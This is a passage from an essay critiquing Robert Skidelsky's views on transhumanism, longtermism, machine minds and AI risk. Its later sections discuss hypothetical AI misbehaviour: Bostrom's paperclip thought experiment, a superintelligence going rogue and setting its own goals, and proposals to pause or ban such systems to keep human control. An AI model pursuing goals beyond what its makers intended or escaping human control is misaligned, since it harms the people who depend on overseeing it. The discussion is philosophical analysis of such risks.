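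Skidelsky used Huxley's *Brave New World* to illustrate how technology could make people subhuman. Bostrom agrees that the novel's inhabitants are subhuman, but he attributes this to rulers who deliberately stunted them and concludes that the novel is no argument against enhancement. His safeguard is to let people decide for themselves which technologies to use. Skidelsky's remark that workers must constantly acquire new skills to "race with the machines" shows the limits of this safeguard. If employers came to prefer enhanced staff, people could still refuse enhancement but might lose their jobs.

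### Spare parts and shoemakers

At the Oratory, Skidelsky said that some parts of a human being are spare parts, which anyone may replace, while the irreplaceable part is what people used to call the soul and now call the mind. He thought it urgent to decide which parts to replace, "so as to avoid being replaced entirely". Artificial hips and cochlear implants are clearly spare parts, but the brain is much harder to classify. Surgeons treat Parkinson's disease with electrodes in the brain, which relieve tremor but sometimes also alter a patient's mood or self-control. Skidelsky's distinction does not settle cases like this, where a spare part for the body can also change the mind.

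Skidelsky's more useful example is a worker who makes shoes while wearing augmented-reality goggles, which lay computer images over the wearer's view of the real world. The goggles show every step, so anyone of normal dexterity can produce an acceptable pair. Skidelsky denied that this enhances the worker. He argued that it would be odd to say such people know how to make shoes, because they are only following instructions.

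Skidelsky's description is correct if the worker still cannot do the job without the goggles, even after long practice. But apprentices also begin by following instructions, and a worker who learns to manage without the goggles has gained a skill. Skidelsky thought people had already lost many genuine skills, such as invisible mending, which they no longer need because they throw away clothes with holes. But he conceded that new technologies also force people to learn new skills.

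The worker in this example becomes more like a machine but no more perfect. At Bard, Skidelsky quoted a related warning, based on the work of the philosopher Shannon Vallor, that people become less intelligent and "more artificial" when digital technology trains them to think like algorithms. This is a different way of replacing humans, and the argument does not assume that imperfection has value. Researchers can also test it by measuring what people can still do for themselves.

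The same worry underlies his criticism of Rick Fernandez, the Google training manager who wanted people to "optimize our lives". The goggles optimise the making of shoes, but the worker has no say in what makes a shoe good. Skidelsky's complaint about confusing process with purpose fits that case well. It fits Max More's position less well, because More wants people to alter themselves by their own standards. Skidelsky could have answered that advertising and envy do much to form those standards, as he argued when explaining why people had not chosen Keynes's three-hour day.

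### Minds and brains

The distinction between spare parts and soul depends on the premise that the mind cannot be reduced to the brain. At the Oratory, Skidelsky defended this premise by pointing to the gap between humans and animals. Animals have brains too, he argued, but only people know who they are and what they are doing. "We never meet a pig that knows it is a pig", he said. He thought that neither evolution nor differences in brain size or complexity could explain this gap. An artificial brain might therefore do everything a human brain does "without being human".

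The gap between humans and other animals is narrower than he supposed. Chimpanzees can recognise themselves in mirrors, and pigs can learn to use a mirror to find food, though that falls well short of knowing that they are pigs. A gap also does not rule out an evolutionary explanation, since the elephant's trunk evolved and no other living animal has one.

A better argument for his premise is that a complete description of what the neurons do when someone tastes coffee seems to leave out what the coffee tastes like. The philosopher David Chalmers concluded from similar arguments that consciousness is not reducible to physical processes. But Chalmers also thinks that a computer with the right organisation would be conscious. If he is right, a machine could have a mind even if minds are irreducible, so Skidelsky needs a further reason to think that only human beings have minds. His religious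 answer, that God gave people a soul, would provide one, but it will not persuade anyone who doubts that God exists.

Most transhumanists hold a different view, functionalism. More explains it as the theory that a mental state consists in its causal role: what produces it, how it affects other mental states, and what behaviour results. Pain, for example, is the state that injury causes and that makes a person want to escape. Anything that plays this role counts as pain, whether it is made of cells or silicon. More imagines surgeons gradually replacing a person's neurons with synthetic parts that work equally well, and suggests that the same mind and personality might persist.

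Skidelsky would have to say either that such parts are impossible or that the mind fades away during the operation while the patient notices nothing and keeps talking normally. The second answer is uncomfortable but not absurd, since the patient would say the same things whether or not the mind had faded. Skidelsky was not entirely consistent about this. According to the glossary of his book, uploading a brain to a computer "would mean immortality, at least for our minds", which assumes that the mind goes wherever a copy of the brain goes.

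### The mathematical results of 2026

Skidelsky also said at the Oratory in June 2024 that machines are "information processors, not knowledge producers". He said they could think, but so far only within games their makers prescribed or instructions their designers gave them. Two mathematical results have since tested this claim.

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number grows only barely faster than *n*, reaching at most *n* to the power 1 + *o*(1), where *o*(1) shrinks to zero as *n* grows. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had disproved this. For infinitely many values of *n*, the model constructed arrangements with at least *n* to the power 1 + δ pairs, for some fixed δ above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014, which is small but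 still contradicts the conjecture, as any fixed positive value would. OpenAI had not trained the model specifically for mathematics. The model's proof used algebraic number theory, which specialists had not expected to be relevant to this problem.

The number theorist Arul Shankar said that the paper showed AI models "having original ingenious ideas". But Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, told Scientific American that the model had used existing mathematical tools and had not invented anything fundamentally new (*OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*). People had also chosen the problem. Skidelsky might have said that the machine was still following instructions, which he allowed could be "quite general". But a doctoral student whose supervisor suggests a problem is following instructions in the same sense, and we accept that the student produces knowledge.

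The other result concerns the Jacobian conjecture, which held that a function built from polynomials must be reversible as a whole if it is reversible near every point. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, found a counterexample with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, as Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports. The function takes three numbers to three numbers and is reversible near every point. But it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same output, so that output can't be traced back to a single input. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the example with proof software in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. The conjecture is false in three or more dimensions and remains open in two.

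Anyone can verify the counterexample with a short calculation, but the calculation doesn't show why it works. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, Terence Tao noted that all the non-constant coefficients (1,329 by his formula) have to cancel, far more than one could expect to arrange by trial and error. He explained that three inputs can share an output because a typical cubic polynomial is the product of three linear factors, so it can be split into a linear part and a quadratic part in three ways. But he had no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for one crucial step. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, complain that the AI provided no explanation.

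A mathematician who had only checked the calculation would be much like Skidelsky's shoemaker, who gets every step right without knowing why the steps produce a shoe. In this case, people supplied an understanding of the machine's steps. The unit distance result is less favourable to Skidelsky because the model produced a whole proof. Thomas Bloom, one of the mathematicians who studied the proof, gave "a moderated yes" when he considered whether it had taught them anything new about the problem.

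Skidelsky's claim is false if knowledge means true and well-supported results that nobody had before, because machines now produce such results. But if producing knowledge requires someone who is aware of knowing, the results don't refute the claim. A proof is equally valid whether or not its author experienced anything while writing it, so we can't use the proof to determine whether the author did. Ability and consciousness also occur separately in familiar cases, such as a pocket calculator, which is better than anyone at arithmetic but presumably feels nothing, or a baby, who feels a great deal but cannot add.

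Skidelsky could therefore still hold that people are unique because they are conscious, but not because they alone make discoveries. This is less comforting than he might have wished, because an employer who needs a theorem has no reason to pay more for a conscious author. He told his Bard audience to worry less about conscious machines than about the machines we already have. The results that count against his view of knowledge also make it harder to dismiss his fear that humans will become redundant.

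## Longtermist ethics and the risk of extinction

Skidelsky's other main complaint was about ethics. He thought Bostrom, Ord and MacAskill had reached a position in which living people hardly matter. At the Oratory and again at Bard, he described the steps in their reasoning roughly as follows.

1. The goal is to maximise the utility of the universe, and the end justifies any means.
2. Everybody's utility counts equally, including that of people not yet born, so the present generation has only a tiny claim on our concern.
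3. Maximising utility amounts to maximising intelligence, which is the capacity to create value.
4. Machines will become more intelligent than people, so they should take over evolution and settle other parts of the universe.
5. Living humans matter only as a means to that future.

The argument depends heavily on its third step, because someone who accepts the first two but thinks that utility is happiness has no reason to want a universe of highly intelligent machines that feel nothing.

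### Ends and means

MacAskill rejects the first step. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of effective altruism's largest donors, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. MacAskill responded that a clear-thinking effective altruist "should strongly oppose 'ends justify the means' reasoning". Daily Nous' *FTX, Moral Philosophy, Public Philosophy* (2022) raises the question of how a movement with utilitarian origins can claim this.

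MacAskill's position is at least consistent. A surgeon can try to save as many patients as possible and still refuse to kill one of them for his organs. A fairer version of Skidelsky's charge is that people may not keep to a rule against killing when they believe that trillions of lives are at stake. If a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction outweighs millions of deaths, that rule has to be very firm. The philosopher Alice Crary (2023) accepts in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* that many longtermists do not contemplate violence, but finds "frighteningly few safeguards" against it in their reasoning.

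*The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) appeals to more than utility to explain why existential risks matter. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists its five reasons. A catastrophe would harm people now alive. It would prevent trillions of good lives, as well as future beauty and achievement. We may owe it to past generations to pass on what they built for us. A civilisation, like a person, ought to be prudent. And if humans are the only rational beings in the universe, their loss would matter on a cosmic scale.

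Only the second reason looks like Skidelsky's argument, but the reviewer warns that the others don't amount to general agreement among moral philosophers. Many philosophers think that creating a miserable person is bad but creating a happy one is not in itself good. Some of them could conclude that a peaceful extinction would be an improvement. Skidelsky therefore misdescribes Ord and MacAskill with the phrase "untrammelled utilitarianism", although Crary is right that longtermism is at its core concerned with producing the best outcomes.

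### Counting the unborn

The second step is more accurate. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley defend "strong longtermism", the claim that in many situations the most important feature of our actions is their effect on the long-run future. Skidelsky quoted a similar claim from Ord, that "almost everything of value lies in the future". But Ord's sentence also lists flourishing, beauty, just societies and discoveries, which hardly supports Skidelsky's claim that Ord cares only about the quantity of utility.

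In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill makes the weaker claim that the long-run future is one key priority. He denies that present and future interests "should always and everywhere be given equal weight". Mises Wire's *Ethics for Inhumans*, a hostile review, quotes this and objects that there will be so many future people that their interests will outweigh present ones anyway. If 80 trillion people are still to be born and each counts for a thousandth as much as a living person, together they would count for as much as 80 billion living people, ten times the number now alive.

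That calculation leaves out how much anyone can do for future people. Plant (2023), in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, notes that MacAskill's test requires an action to have effects that are significant, that last, and that would not have happened anyway. Plant finds no historical example that convincingly passes. MacAskill's main candidate is the abolition of slavery, but even if the early abolitionists ended it 300 years sooner, that is a short time on the book's million-year scale. Plant also doubts that we can benefit people whose existence depends on what we do.

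Skidelsky spent only half a sentence on the problem of prediction, calling longtermists' claims to foresee the effects of their actions "hubristic". This objection deserved more space than the supposed worship of intelligence. It is weaker against the case for preventing extinction, because we can know that extinction is permanent without a detailed forecast. But people already have good reasons not to want to die in a catastrophe, so Plant doubts that longtermism changes our priorities much.

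### From intelligence to machines

Ord does write that intelligence, creativity and language set early humans apart, but he is explaining how they spread across the earth, and he immediately adds that a lone human in the wilderness "would be nothing exceptional". He credits cooperation. His hopes for the future begin with an end to disease, poverty and injustice. MacAskill measures the value of an outcome by its total wellbeing, or something very close to that.

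Bostrom gives Skidelsky a little more support. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, notes that Bostrom defines existential risk in terms of "Earth-originating intelligent life" and treats enhancement as necessary for survival. But when Bostrom calculated in 2003 what humanity would lose by delaying space settlement by one second, he counted lives, more than 10<sup>29</sup>. So neither Ord nor MacAskill equates value with intelligence, and Bostrom did not in his most famous calculation.

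On the fourth step, longtermists accept that something other than *Homo sapiens* may one day inherit the earth. Greaves writes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that it would not in itself be cause for concern if our descendants evolved into a distinct species. Ord thinks that preserving humanity forever as it is now might squander its legacy. But he puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century at one in ten, his highest estimate for any single threat. He wants humanity to make itself safe first and then spend a long period, the "Long Reflection", working out what future would be best, which leaves the choice of successors to people.

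The last step is unfair to Ord, who pledged part of his income after finding that his money could do hundreds of times as much good for the poor as for himself. But it does fit an argument Crary found in the longtermist Nick Beckstead's 2013 doctoral thesis. Beckstead argued that saving lives in rich countries matters substantially more for humanity's future than saving lives in poor countries, because people in rich countries are more innovative and productive. He later added a note denying that their lives are intrinsically more valuable, but his argument still depends on ranking living people by what they contribute to the future, which is what Skidelsky objected to.

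### One movement or several

Skidelsky treated longtermism and transhumanism as one movement, and some scholars agree with him. Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, calls effective altruism "a Trojan horse for transhumanism". She cites a 2002 strategy paper in which James Hughes advised fellow transhumanists to win public support by emphasising safety and fairness. She also finds that the longtermist agenda, from space settlement to superintelligence, is much the same as the one transhumanists had promoted since the late 1990s.

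Ough (2025) reports in *The Misfit Prodigy* that Ord was one of the first researchers Bostrom chose for his institute, and the two men published together in 2006, before effective altruism existed. But personal connections and a shared agenda do not show that the work on poverty was a disguise. Ord writes that he came to existential risk "only reluctantly", and MacAskill recalls that the idea of helping unknown future people at first left him cold. People hiding their motives might say the same, but they would be less likely to spend years raising money for bed nets.

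Skidelsky also got the order of events wrong when he said at the Oratory that effective altruism had "evolved into a vision of immortality". Organised transhumanism is at least a decade older than effective altruism. In both lectures he credited Émile Torres with calling transhumanism perhaps "the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today", but his reference list shows that the phrase comes from Torres's essay "Against Longtermism". Torres feared that people would excuse present harm for the sake of an enormous future, which is a danger of longtermism rather than of transhumanism as such.

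### What Skidelsky feared

In his 2024 interview with the Institute for New Economic Thinking, Skidelsky distinguished two kinds of extinction. He took his list of physical extinction threats from the historian Misha Glenny: nuclear war, global warming, pandemics and dependence on networks that may one day fail. If the networks stopped, he said, much of the human race would starve. He thought AI made these threats worse by encouraging people to believe that better technology could deal with all of them. He also mentioned technology that escapes human control, but called it only "slightly alarming".

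In spiritual extinction, people survive but lose their freedom, purpose and judgment. Skidelsky said they become "zombie-like and prisoners of a logic that is essentially alien". He said that being made redundant could lead to spiritual extinction.

Ord ranks the physical threats differently. He estimates the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at about one in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change, and one in 30 for engineered pandemics. These figures cover only disasters from which humanity could never recover. A war that killed a billion people might not count, but Skidelsky still had good reason to fear it.

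Skidelsky and Ord are closer on spiritual extinction than Skidelsky realised. Ord's existential catastrophes include a permanent dystopia, in which people survive in "a failed world with no way back". The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews thinks that more moral theories support preventing such a dystopia than support preventing extinction, since even people who see no value in creating happy lives object to creating miserable ones. But Ord requires the loss to be permanent, while Skidelsky was worried about one that had already begun.

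### Whether anyone can build a superintelligence

Skidelsky's statements about superintelligence are hard to reconcile. In *The Machine Age*, he wrote, "Science tells us that we cannot create such a being". Poole quoted the sentence in his November 2023 review for The Spectator and replied, "No it doesn't". He argued that true AI did not yet exist, so the only science of it was the one its would-be makers were still drafting.

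A month later, Skidelsky (2023) wrote in *How to Prevent an AI Apocalypse* that an apocalypse caused by AI "seems increasingly plausible". OpenAI's board had meanwhile dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly over fears that AI could lead to human extinction, then reinstated him within days. Skidelsky concluded that commercial haste was overriding caution.

The two statements are compatible if AI could cause an apocalypse without being superintelligent, for instance by helping to start a nuclear war. This reading fits the Bard lecture, where Skidelsky told his audience to worry about the machines we already have. It fits the December column less well, because he had just described there the fear of a superintelligence going rogue, and a warning from Google's former chief executive, Eric Schmidt, about systems that improve themselves and set their own goals.

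A better reading is that "such a being" meant a machine with a mind. Skidelsky did not think that a brain, natural or artificial, was enough for a mind. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires only performance, so a machine could meet it and destroy humanity without being aware of anything. This reading removes the contradiction, but it also makes the book's denial irrelevant to safety.

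At the Oratory, Skidelsky said that the arrival of machine self-awareness "cannot be in doubt", though he may only have been reporting what materialists believe. He then called superintelligence "even more fanciful". He probably never had a firm view. Poole made the stronger case, and the mathematical results of 2026 make it even harder to cite science against the possibility of superintelligence.

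### A morality for machines

Skidelsky rejected the plan to build a benevolent superintelligence because it could get its morals only from people, who disagree with one another. "Why should super-intelligent AIs be effective altruists?" he asked at Bard. He told the Institute for New Economic Thinking that even a simple rule against harming humans would leave machines free to fight one another, and that people do not agree on what harm is. Grba similarly complains that AI researchers often assume human interests are compatible and can be turned into straightforward rules.

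Making a machine do what people want may be harder than getting people to agree on morals. In Bostrom's best-known thought experiment, the owners of a paperclip factory ask a powerful AI to increase output, and it converts the earth into paperclip factories. Nobody in the story disagrees about morals, but the machine does exactly what the owners asked for, which is not what they wanted. People who disagree about a great deal could still agree that a machine must not kill everybody, and that minimal agreement would be useful if anyone knew how to make a machine follow it.

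Skidelsky's argument is more persuasive as a reason for not building the machine. A machine that ruled the world benevolently would have to decide almost every moral question, whereas people can go on disagreeing if they don't build one. But he also wanted every restriction on AI to be based on an account of what it is to be human, and people disagree about that too. A ban on machines that nobody can control would not need such an account.

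### Military AI and neo-Luddism

By July 2025, Skidelsky considered military AI "the most frightening part" of the story. He argued that the need to stay ahead of its enemies would override any limit a country might accept for the common good. He conceded that governments had restricted poison gas and nuclear weapons, but those were specific weapons that inspectors could identify, whereas military AI is spread across drones, surveillance, hacking and command systems. He feared that, unlike earlier weapons research, it would produce no civilian benefits "because there won't be any civilians left".

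He was probably right that a treaty on battlefield software would be hard to enforce. But training the largest AI models takes enormous data centres full of specialised chips, which are much easier to find than a program in a drone. An agreement against superintelligence might therefore be easier to police than the treaty he despaired of.

He based his neo-Luddism on the view that further innovation brings small benefits and growing dangers. In his December 2023 column, he had argued that regulation tends to come too late and suggested that a neo-Luddite would ask why affluent societies that already produce enough still try to maximise growth. His remedies included slowing the destruction of jobs and imposing heavy wealth taxes to replace lost incomes.

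The comparison works better for a comfortable person in a rich country than for someone with malaria. It also treats innovation as a single quantity, when some inventions, such as a quick test for new viruses, reduce the danger. Bostrom and many effective altruists favour "differential development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Gleiberman objects that they assume their own values should determine which technologies are dangerous and which are protective. A neo-Luddite who wanted to keep medical research would face the same difficulty.

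### Pause, halt or ban

Skidelsky was wrong when he said at the Oratory that the most transhumanists would offer was a "pause for reflection" before AI advanced further. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI theorist who had belonged to a transhumanist group called the Extropians, had already written in Time magazine in March 2023 that a six-month pause was not enough, and called for an indefinite, worldwide stop to large training runs. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares argue that nobody knows how to give a superintelligence the goals its makers intend, and they call for an international treaty to halt work on it.

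Skidelsky could have answered that such people still want the machine eventually. Gleiberman quotes Soares, who wrote in 2018 that never building machines with general intelligence would be a tragedy comparable to being wiped out by them. Gleiberman also quotes Bostrom, who said in 2015 that never developing machine intelligence would be "a huge tragedy". The line from Ord that Skidelsky used as evidence also concerns "a permanent freeze on technology", which a person can oppose while still supporting a long ban on one kind of machine.

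Longtermist arithmetic can justify even a very long delay. Suppose humanity could flourish for a billion years. Waiting ten million years would mean losing one per cent of that future, so the wait would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than one percentage point. Ten million years is fifty times Ord's estimate of the age of our species.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did many people with no connection to transhumanism. Skidelsky had made a similar but vaguer proposal that July, writing that a pause might ideally end in a global agreement "to ban, or at least slow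 down" certain types of research.

The proposal closest to what he had described came after his death, from OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, November 2026) reported that they want AI companies to agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, and to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They added that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. This goes further than a pause, because it accepts that superintelligence may never be built. But their suggested yardstick, how well a model predicts text, measures what the model can do, not whether people can control it.
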